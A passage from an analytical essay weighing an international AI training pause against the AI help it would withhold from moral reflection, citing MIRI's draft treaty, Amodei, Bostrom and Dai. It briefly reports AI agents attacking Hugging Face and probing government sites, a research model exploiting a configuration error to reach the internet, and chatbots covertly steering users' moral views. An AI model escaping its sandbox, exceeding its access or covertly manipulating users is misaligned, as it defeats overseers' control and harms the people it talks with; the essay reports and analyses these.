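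The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has worked out what such a ban might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the computers carry out, and suggest these limits:

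- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

This is stricter than the treaty in the example, because the ceiling is below what companies have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted training compute. But people could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues see no practical way to stop people using models that developers have published in full, and they want to preserve safe uses of the rest. They also would not control prompting, which means giving a model written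 instructions. CONSIDER's three agents and the steps of a forecasting system consist largely of such instructions.

The draft also leaves room for a lot of retraining. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Adapting a model with 100 billion parameters using a million pages of moral discussion, at 500 tokens a page, would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the level at which anyone has to ask permission. The upper limit for existing models would allow more than 300 million pages. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model makes many attempts at each problem, but modest projects would fit under the limits too.

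The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would end it once certain conditions were met, including a record of success in alignment research over several years and an established consensus that its methods worked. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Better moral judgement isn't one of the conditions, so the halt could end just as people were making progress on the questions in premise 1.

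### Pacing and the pauses of 2026

The best-known appeals from inside the AI companies in 2026 asked for less than a pause. In July, 1,224 employees of leading companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not a change of pace now. In their view, people might one day want "the option to buy time", so that safeguards and supervision could catch up with new dangers (quoted in Reece 2026).

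Amodei went a step further in September and called for AI companies to slow down. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would check their work. He hopes this might gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and he lists more time for public deliberation as one of the benefits. Under his plan the assembly would still get better models, only later, so premise 3 applies in a much weaker form.

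Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first reason seems to apply only to an American pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody, as the treaty does.

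Some halts happened in 2026, but they were short and unrelated to moral reflection. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training and some use of its frontier models in its research clusters. Under procedures introduced in August, the responsible teams must immediately pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm (Forlini 2026).

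A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It covered training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, so it limited the use of existing models as well as halting training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had tightened its security and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, barred internet access during frontier training. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. It also quotes President Trump saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which makes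 an agreement like MIRI's look unlikely.

Unlike a training cap, limits on the use of released models can cut off AI that the public already relies on. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. If the assembly had built its forecasting system on Fable 5 alone, the system would have stopped working while the assembly was deliberating.

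### What existing models could still provide

Premise 3 depends on the difference between the AI help people have now and the help they would get without a pause. That difference could be small. Suppose existing AI could do nine-tenths of some piece of moral reflection 80 times as fast as people, as it may already do with some forecasting research. This assumption is generous for most moral questions. By Amdahl's formula, people using AI would then finish the whole task about 9 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI doing the same nine-tenths would raise this only to 10 times, so a treaty that left people with existing models would make them about a tenth slower than they would otherwise be.

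The loss is much larger if stronger models could do things that people now have to do themselves. If AI's share of the work rose from 90 to 99 per cent, still at 80 times human speed, the overall speedup would rise from 9 times to about 45. The critic therefore has to show that future AI could do more of the work, for instance by judging philosophical arguments reliably, and not only that it would be faster.

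Many people also get much less out of existing models than they could. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten best bots did far better than the whole field pooled, although the builders could buy access to many of the same models. Much of that gap probably reflects how well the builders used the models, though luck may explain some of it. Tools such as CONSIDER are also at an early stage, and people could keep improving them under the treaty.

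A cap would also give researchers a fixed set of models to study. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait five to ten months to learn how long AI's persuasive effects lasted. Companies now replace their best models in that time, and nobody knows how far the results apply to the new ones. If the same models stayed in use for ten years, a finding about which ones flatter their users would still be useful to a government several years later. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into building AI well. He means safety research, but much the same could be true of research on how AI affects people's moral thinking.

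OpenAI's September pause is a small example of existing AI doing the work that a pause was for. Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and engineers fixed them. This worked partly because an escape is easy to recognise. People have no such clear sign when an AI finds a flaw in a moral theory.

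Computing power could also move from training to use. Suppose a company uses 60 of every 100 chips to develop models and 40 to answer users (invented figures). If it switched all 60 to answering users under a cap, it could answer two and a half times as many questions, or spend two and a half times as long on each. MIRI's draft would allow this, since it keeps the chips running in monitored buildings and lets people keep using existing models. The gain may be smaller in practice, because companies buy many of their chips to develop better models and might buy fewer under a cap.

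Extra computing power would also help some parts of reflection more than others. A forecasting system can use it to read more documents and combine more estimates. But Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer hardly improved their judgement of philosophical arguments, so running the same model for longer is a poor substitute for a better model where AI is weakest.

### What a training cap would take away

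A cap on the size of training runs would not stay effective for ten years unless governments also restricted research. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Their draft lets people own as many as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Such a cluster would take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. After ten more years of progress at the same rate, it could produce an equally capable model in about 18 minutes.

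The draft also restricts AI research, which could affect the adaptation that moral tools need. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, sparing specialised systems while stopping progress towards more capable general ones. That distinction works well enough for a self-driving car, but philosophical competence is harder to separate from general ability, since the two rose together in Cooper and colleagues' tests. The draft lists training algorithms and the preparation of training data among the methods used to create frontier models. If the restrictions covered all research on those methods, they could block new ways to train a model on expert-graded arguments, and might also block research on Forethought's idea of having systems improve by working against copies of themselves.

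The technical body in MIRI's draft could grant exceptions, including for training above the ceiling. It might grant one for a moral adviser, but the United States and China could each veto it. Either government might be more reluctant to approve a system designed to help citizens question their values than a tool for detecting tumours, particularly if the system encouraged them to question the government's values.

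The other possible loss is help that no existing model can give. Cooper and colleagues tested models released up to August 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since, so which models count as existing depends on when a treaty begins. Still, nobody has shown that any model can make reliable progress on the question of how many people there should be. Bentham's Bulldog's ladder, in which each generation of AI philosophers judges the next, would soon reach the cap, and so would Shulman's plan to compare the ethical views of several superintelligences. The critic's largest speed-ups probably depend on such systems.

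Premise 3 therefore holds for a training cap, but the size of the loss depends heavily on premise 2. If AI's contribution to reflection continues to be mostly research, forecasting and organising discussion, the treaty withholds modest improvements to tools people would still have. If AI would soon have become a better moral philosopher than any human, the loss could be enormous. The tests so far don't settle which is more likely.

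### Which harms a pause removes

A training cap would not prevent any of the harms that existing models can do. Teng and colleagues shifted people's moral ratings by giving a chatbot hidden instructions, and MIRI's draft doesn't count instructions as training. The AI systems that out-persuaded champion debaters would also stay legal. A cap also wouldn't make different models' answers less alike, or stop millions of people from asking the same AI adviser about assisted dying.

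A pause could even make flattery worse. Companies that can't compete by building more capable models may try harder to make existing ones more pleasant to use, and users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering version. MIRI's draft treaty allows enough retraining for some of this. This is a guess about how companies would behave, but a government that signed the treaty would do well to test for flattery from the first year.

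The cap would slow the growth of these harms. Persuasion may become more effective as models learn more about people and reason better, and the treaty would hold back part of that increase. It would also ease one of Wei Dai's worries, that AI might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. Releasing fewer new models might weaken the feedback loop between models and their users that Qiu and colleagues describe, but the loop could continue on a smaller scale because companies could still retrain existing models on what people write.

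Ten years into the treaty, a frozen model that still had the moral outlook of 2026 might hold back users whose views would otherwise have changed, much as the out-of-date assistants do in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations. The retraining limits in MIRI's draft leave room to update the model, but somebody would have to decide what to teach it.

Only a limit on running existing models would directly reduce the harms people face today, but a general limit would also take away the help. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would also have to control the use of any already trained system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. For everyday manipulation, a government could try a narrower rule, such as banning hidden instructions to change users' moral views while leaving research tools alone. The monitoring in MIRI's draft wouldn't enforce that rule. Its inspectors would check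 whether chips are training a model or running one, which wouldn't distinguish a conversation that flatters a man about eating bacon from one that tells him how farmers keep pigs.

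## Whether the time gained makes up for the help lost

The critic's fourth premise is that the time a pause gains does not make up for the help it withholds. Suppose the treaty did deprive the citizens' assembly of a great deal of AI help. The assembly's ten years could still allow more reflection than that help would have produced, especially if the assembly got the stronger AI afterwards. Much depends on how long people have between the end of the treaty and the first irreversible decision.

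### A model with invented numbers

If present AI tools double the pace of reflection, a year under the treaty yields as much reflection as two years without AI. If later AI would make reflection ten times as fast, a year with it yields as much as ten. Nobody has measured either figure. Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a speedup roughly matching the second, with a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers. Moral reflection may speed up less, because people have to do part of it at their own pace.

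Suppose too that people have two years with the later AI before somebody uses it to do something irreversible, such as settling other star systems according to one set of values. Without the treaty, they get two years at 10 units, which makes 20. With it, they first get ten years at 2 units, which also makes 20. Then the treaty ends, companies build the stronger AI, and the two years with it add another 20, for a total of 40. The critic may well be right that two years with better AI are worth ten without it, but under the treaty people get both.

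Her objection succeeds if people will tolerate only a little pausing. Suppose the public and the two governments will never accept more than two years in total. If they pause now, those years yield 4 units. If they wait until the stronger AI exists and pause then, before anyone does anything irreversible, the same two years yield 20.

The objection to pausing also succeeds if a pause doesn't move the deadline. A country outside the treaty might build superintelligence in ten years whatever the others do. Having the stronger AI for all ten years would then yield 100 units, while a five-year pause would reduce the total to 60, with five years at 2 units a year and five at 10.

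| Situation | Units with no pause now | Units with a pause now |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year pause, and two years with stronger AI follow in any case | 20 | 40 |
| People will accept only two years of pausing, now or later | 40 | 24 |
| Deadline in ten years whatever happens, five-year pause | 100 | 60 |

(The totals in the middle row include the 20 units from the last two years.)

Most real cases lie somewhere between a deadline that moves with the pause and one that stays put. Let D be the number of years until the deadline if nobody pauses, T the length of the pause, and k the number of years by which each year of pausing postpones the deadline. As long as the pause ends before the deadline,

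units = 2T + 10(D + kT − T) = 10D + (10k − 8)T

So a pause adds reflection only if k is greater than 0.8, meaning that each year of pausing postpones the irreversible decisions by more than about nine and a half months. The threshold is lower if present tools are better. If they already gave a factor of 9, as they might for work that is mostly research, five weeks per year of pausing would be enough.

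Many of the decisions that premise 1 is about, such as settling the galaxy or handing a government over to superintelligent machines, can't be carried out without advanced AI or the technologies it would bring. A pause that binds everyone able to build such AI, like the one under the treaty in the example, should therefore postpone these decisions by almost as long as it lasts. A pause by one country with a rival six months behind would postpone them by much less, so the critic's fourth premise is much stronger against unilateral pauses.

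Measuring reflection in these units also assumes that all reflection is alike, which undervalues the pause. A country could pass an assisted dying law and see its five-year results in ten years but not in two, however clever the AI. The same assumption could also undervalue better AI, if it found arguments that people with present tools would never find.

The model also implies that the critic should prefer a later pause. If governments could start a ten-year pause after the stronger AI arrived, and maintain it as reliably as an earlier one, those years would yield 100 units instead of 20. But people who have published on the timing question largely disagree about whether a later pause would be possible.

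### One pause or several

Tom Davidson and Wei Dai argued about this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Dai was surprised by MacAskill's view that a pause should wait until AI reaches human level. Dai objects that many chances to improve the future come early in the transition to advanced AI, and that people too busy to take them lose them for good.

Dai listed what people could do during a pause that started now. They could try to make AI better at philosophy, perhaps by first working out what makes a philosophical method good, a subject called metaphilosophy. They could ask AI companies to consider building systems that are unsure about morality and aim to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and they could look for ways to make such systems safer. They could also tell more people about these problems, so that more would be working on them when development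 resumed. Dai thinks this could decide whether the first human-level AIs advise people critically or flatter them and give them bad advice.

Davidson replied that a pause would do more good on every item, "plausibly by 10x", if it came once AI could help with the work. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. By his figure, the treaty's ten-year pause would do as much good as a one-year pause in 2028. He called these views very tentative and said a world about to agree on an international pause would be better than the actual one.

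Dai then asked why there could be only one pause. The inspectors, agreements and precedent left by a first pause would make a second one easier. If the first lasted until people knew how to build AI with good philosophical judgement, later pauses would also be more productive, because the AI available then would be better at helping with moral reflection.

The model above leaves this out because it assumes the later factor is 10. Suppose that without the pause, companies build AI that is very good at engineering and persuasion but no help with moral questions, so the later factor is only 1. People then get 2 units in the two years before the deadline. If a five-year pause fixes the problem, they get 10 units during the pause and 20 afterwards. Dai thinks the later factor could even fall below 1, because AI that makes bad arguments sound good would slow philosophy down.

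Davidson had been thinking of pausing as something people can do only so much of, and spoke of "limited chips to spend on pausing". He thinks this makes sense if less responsible developers are catching up, or if people now alive would die because of the delay. He accepted that one pause might make another more likely, but thought it could also make another less likely if people saw nothing useful come of the first. He thinks a pause just after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He also asked whether today's AI was good enough for Dai's plan to work.

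Cooper and colleagues found that models improved at judging arguments as they improved in general, which suggests that philosophical skill may come with the stronger models that a pause forbids. But companies have probably put far less effort into training AI on philosophy than on code, so nobody knows how much deliberate training could improve existing models' philosophical skill. Dai's case is strongest if the main obstacle is that companies have neglected philosophy, and Davidson's is strongest if it is that models aren't yet capable enough.

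Davidson also suggested slowing down instead of stopping. With the same total delay, a slowdown would give researchers a series of AI systems, each somewhat better than the last, so they could fix problems as they arose. In the model, if the pace of reflection rose steadily from 2 to 10 over ten years, it would average 6, and people would get 60 units of reflection instead of 20.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* ended in disaster, has since published a plan with his team for slowing AI development. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement of AI by AI, and superintelligence would arrive only in 2040, after a cautious decade. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview with him about the plan, say economic growth would still roughly double every year during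 the slowdown.

During a slowdown, a citizens' assembly would have to deliberate while the economy changed drastically and its AI advisers grew more persuasive each year, which would make calm reflection difficult. A slowdown produces more reflection than a full stop only if people can still keep up with events and nobody uses the partly improved AI to do something irreversible in the meantime.

### Whether waiting makes a pause harder

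The case for a later pause depends on governments being able to start one when the time comes. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted this in a short piece published in 2026. She argues that stopping takes time, so people who wait for the ideal moment will miss it. She also thinks a first pause would make a second much more likely, since many people now oppose pausing only because they believe it is impossible. Nobody can be sure how dangerous the newest models are, so by the time everyone agrees that they are dangerous, it will be late to start a pause.

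Readers compared her claim about precedent with the pandemic. One doubted that countries were better prepared for another pandemic than in 2020, given how bitter the politics of the restrictions became. Others answered that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers a little more evidence. It paused some of its training in the summer and again in September, so the first pause didn't make it unwilling to stop again. But these pauses lasted days or weeks and were made for security reasons, and one company's decisions show little about whether voters would accept a second ten-year treaty after a disappointing first one.

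Another reader pointed out that recent US export controls had made Fable 5, a leading model, unavailable for weeks, which suggests that a government can restrict AI sharply when it wants to. However, the controls stopped people from using that model but not from developing the next one. An international agreement would take much longer. One reader, sketching the likely course of negotiations, expected the first round to fail and the eventual agreement to take effect two years after governments had reached it. If so, people who want a pause in 2028 need to press for it now, and for the moment Davidson and Grace would be supporting the same campaign. Davidson says as much, and accepts that arguing over the exact date might do harm.

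Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds several reasons to expect resistance to grow. AI that can do most human work would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against any halt. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research on stronger AI, and probably by more, because improvements in ability are easier to measure than improvements in safety. If one person with the latest model can do work that once took a team of specialists, inspectors will have a much harder time finding violators. He also thinks AI could change society so much that no plan made today would still work.

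He names a consideration on the other side. Many people already dislike AI, and if it starts taking their jobs, public anger might outweigh the money. Nobody can say which force will be stronger. But the model shows how large the difference in political chances has to be. A year of pausing with the later AI is worth five years of pausing now, so if both pauses would last equally long, the early one has the higher expected yield only if it is more than five times as likely to happen. On Davidson's figure, it has to be more than ten times as likely. (This counts only reflection during the pause itself, and leaves out whatever a first pause does for a second.)

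Dickens also considers companies that plan to keep their lead and use it for safety work at the last minute. Their managers would have to choose between losing their profits for certain by pausing and risking a catastrophe that might not happen. He doesn't trust anyone to judge the risk fairly in that position. The same worry applies to moral reflection, because a company that could sell a superhuman adviser tomorrow has a strong motive to decide that people have reflected enough.

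### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards AI that could do nearly everything people can, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and who might wait for a better surgeon but not for ever.

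His simplest model of timing shows how the advice arises. People now have about 40 years left on average, so their yearly risk of death, m, is 1/40. If superintelligence goes well and ends ageing, their life expectancy becomes about 1,400 years, and the risk, n, falls to 1/1,400. If it goes badly, everyone dies. The chance of that is p today and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. The wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is

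wait = (1/r) × ln( p(m + r) / (m − n) )

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk today is 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, people should wait about eight months. If the risk today is 50 per cent, they should wait about nine years.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom argues that safety research will go unusually fast just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then hardly any progress. A short pause at that stage is therefore worth more than an equally long pause before it. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is better to hurry beforehand.

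The advice applies to moral reflection only by analogy. Part of the burst might also occur there, since people could test a real AI moral adviser for flattery and compare its judgement with that of experts as soon as it existed. The assembly's own work has no such burst. Its members need just as long to understand one another, and a widow needs just as long to form her view of the law, whether the adviser is a month or ten years old.

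Bostrom also counts a different harm from waiting, the deaths of living people. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, which comes to more than 600 million over the treaty's ten years. That is a serious reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that people would reflect worse if they waited. His calculation also considers only people who already exist and leaves out digital minds with moral status, while premise 1 is largely about future people and digital minds. He leaves the impersonal view, which counts future generations, for later work. He notes that in a 2003 paper he found that very long delays could be best on that view if they made catastrophe less likely.

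Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and several of them matter for moral reflection. Like Davidson, he fears that an early pause would look pointless and make people unwilling to pause when it mattered. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, including those that better AI could have reduced. And if chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people no time to adjust.

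The leap would reduce the treaty's benefit but might not eliminate it. If people have only six months with the stronger AI after the treaty ends, instead of two years, they get 20 units during the treaty and 5 afterwards. That total of 25 is still slightly more than the 20 they would have had without the treaty. The advantage disappears only if they get no time with the stronger AI. But this result depends on the invented factor for how much present tools help. If those tools gave no help, people would get 10 units during the treaty and 5 afterwards, which is less than the 20 they would have had without pausing.

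### Returns to delay

So far, every unit of reflection has counted equally, but the hundredth year of thinking about a question may add much less than the first. MacAskill and Dai disagreed about this in the comments on MacAskill's essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which urges the effective altruism movement to work on making the transition to advanced AI go well. This matters for the treaty because it affects whether a long pause is worth the effort needed to get one.

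MacAskill supports slowing down what he calls a software-only intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. He thinks the value of stretching this period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. If it grows logarithmically, each doubling adds the same amount, so stretching the period from six months to a year would be worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He suspects the shorter stretch is worth even more, because researchers usually make the easiest gains first, more work on a fully solved problem adds nothing, and even a short delay keeps people from being taken by surprise.

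Dai gave three reasons why long delays might be worth more than that. One is that people might have to solve several problems, with failure on any of them losing most of the future's value. He offered two functions to compare:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) and f(x)⁴

If x is the years of delay and f is the chance of solving one problem, then f is one half with no delay, and every ten years of delay halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and their outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all of them is f⁴.

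| Years of delay | One problem (f) | Four problems (f⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the one before. With four, the first decade adds about 0.25, the second slightly more, 0.27, and later decades add less. The gain per year peaks at ten years with four problems, and would peak at twenty with eight and thirty with sixteen. Someone who ended the pause after a year because it had brought little visible progress would be stopping while the yearly gain was still rising.

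Dai's example is mathematically sound, but its result depends on treating the problems as independent and on the ten-year halving time. If good institutions would help with all the problems at once, as Cotton-Barratt's picture of a self-correcting society suggests, success on one would make success on the others likelier, and the curve would look more like f. With a ten-year halving time, going from six months of delay to a year adds only about 0.01 on Dai's f⁴, while going from ten years to twenty adds 0.27. With a single problem, the gap is smaller but still there, at about 0.02 and 0.125. So the disagreement is at least partly about how hard the problems are.

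This is awkward for MacAskill, because the toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* multiplies several independent factors to show how easily one failure could lose most of the future's value. Anyone persuaded by that model has a reason to think that success on several problems multiplies too. Nobody knows how many problems there are. In a conversation with Moorhouse, Dai spoke of "illegible problems", which Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as crucially important issues that hardly anyone has noticed. The more of these problems there are, the longer the rising part of the curve is.

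Dai's curve for four problems can be applied to the earlier cases if x counts units of reflection instead of calendar years, a step Dai didn't take. With no pause, 20 units give a 59 per cent chance of solving all four, and the ten-year treaty raises it to 88 per cent. If people will accept only two years of pausing, using them now gives 67 per cent and saving them gives 88. With a fixed deadline in ten years, the five-year pause loses the 40 units the critic described, but the chance falls only from 99.8 per cent to 97, because people with 60 units have already done most of the useful work. A pause lasting the whole ten years would lower the chance to 59 per cent.

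His second reason is that new and cleverer people might join the work during the delay. His third is that humanity might at some point learn enough to make a good decision about AI as a whole, such as to wait until the overall risk is acceptably low. The last bit of progress to that threshold would be enormously valuable, and a pause that ended just short of it would miss much of the value. Dai added that his main argument doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, because he thinks some problems probably need decades anyway, such as understanding consciousness well enough to know which AI systems can suffer.

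MacAskill also pointed out that people can make progress without delaying AI. They can train AI to work on these problems months earlier than companies otherwise would, and make sure that important decision-makers listen to the results. That is close to the critic's own proposal. Dai thinks this approach could backfire badly, because people can only use their own judgement to tell whether the AI has made progress, and AI may find it easier to fool them than to solve the problems. He also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the results.

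Another participant in the discussion asked Dai what he would do without a pause. He answered that people are very bad at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice from AI would help a lot and might matter more than philosophical skill. Such an adviser could tell a philanthropist with a billion dollars which questions to ask. Dai's answer partly supports the critic, because in a pause people would lose AI advice on whether, when and how to pause. But people would still have to decide whether to trust that advice, and Dai expects that key decision-makers wouldn't trust it by default.

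### Relinquishment and cleverer people

In the model, even a permanent ban on the stronger AI eventually gives people more reflection than any hurried use of AI, if nothing cuts their reflection short. The critic's argument looks strongest against such a ban, because the AI's help is lost for good. But people who never build the AI still reflect at 2 units a year. After ten years they have 20 units, as much as two years with the stronger AI would have given them, and after a century they have 200.

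The comparison fails if human thought has a ceiling. A chimpanzee couldn't learn algebra in a million years, and some moral questions may be just as far beyond people. If people with present tools can never get past what 15 units would bring, a thousand years won't get them to what 20 would bring. Nobody knows whether such a ceiling exists or where it is. Philosophers have argued seriously about population ethics for only about half a century, which is too short to show that they are stuck.

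Waiting a very long time is also dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. If wars, pandemics and other disasters had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation (an invented figure), the chance of surviving a century would be about 90 per cent, and of surviving a thousand years about 37 per cent. Bostrom expects the risk from other technologies to grow, and thinks that superintelligence, if it went well, could reduce it.

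He also warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. He compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the treaty was due to end, the people in charge could find a good reason to wait a little longer, and so could their successors. Competition normally ends such delays, but a treaty that binds everyone removes it. Supporters of a temporary pause therefore have a reason to write down what would end it, which is difficult because nobody has a test that shows when humanity has reflected enough.

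Dai prefers a long pause combined with making people more intelligent, for example by genetic means. Bostrom describes a similar proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By his account, they want an indefinite global ban on advanced AI but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and they suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world do it safely.

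Enhancement could raise the limit of human thought, and it would let people speed up reflection without handing it to machines. If a pause in the model lasts fifty years and cleverer people raise the pace from 2 units a year to 6 halfway through, total reflection is 200 units instead of 100. Dai expects several such boosts, one from each new generation that grows up.

The main difficulty is time. Genetic enhancement of children can't help a ten-year pause, because a child conceived on the day the two governments signed the treaty would be nine years old when it ended. It suits a pause of several decades, which is much harder to get and more likely to become permanent. A method that worked on adults would be faster, but people would still have to develop and test it.

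Enhancement also raises moral questions that people would have to answer before they had its help. Parents would decide for children who can't consent, and richer families or countries might get the advantages first. Enhancement wouldn't remove all the limits on moral reflection either. Condorcet was one of the cleverest people of his century and still got emancipation wrong. If Anderson is right, Condorcet's mistake came from a lack of pressure from enslaved people.
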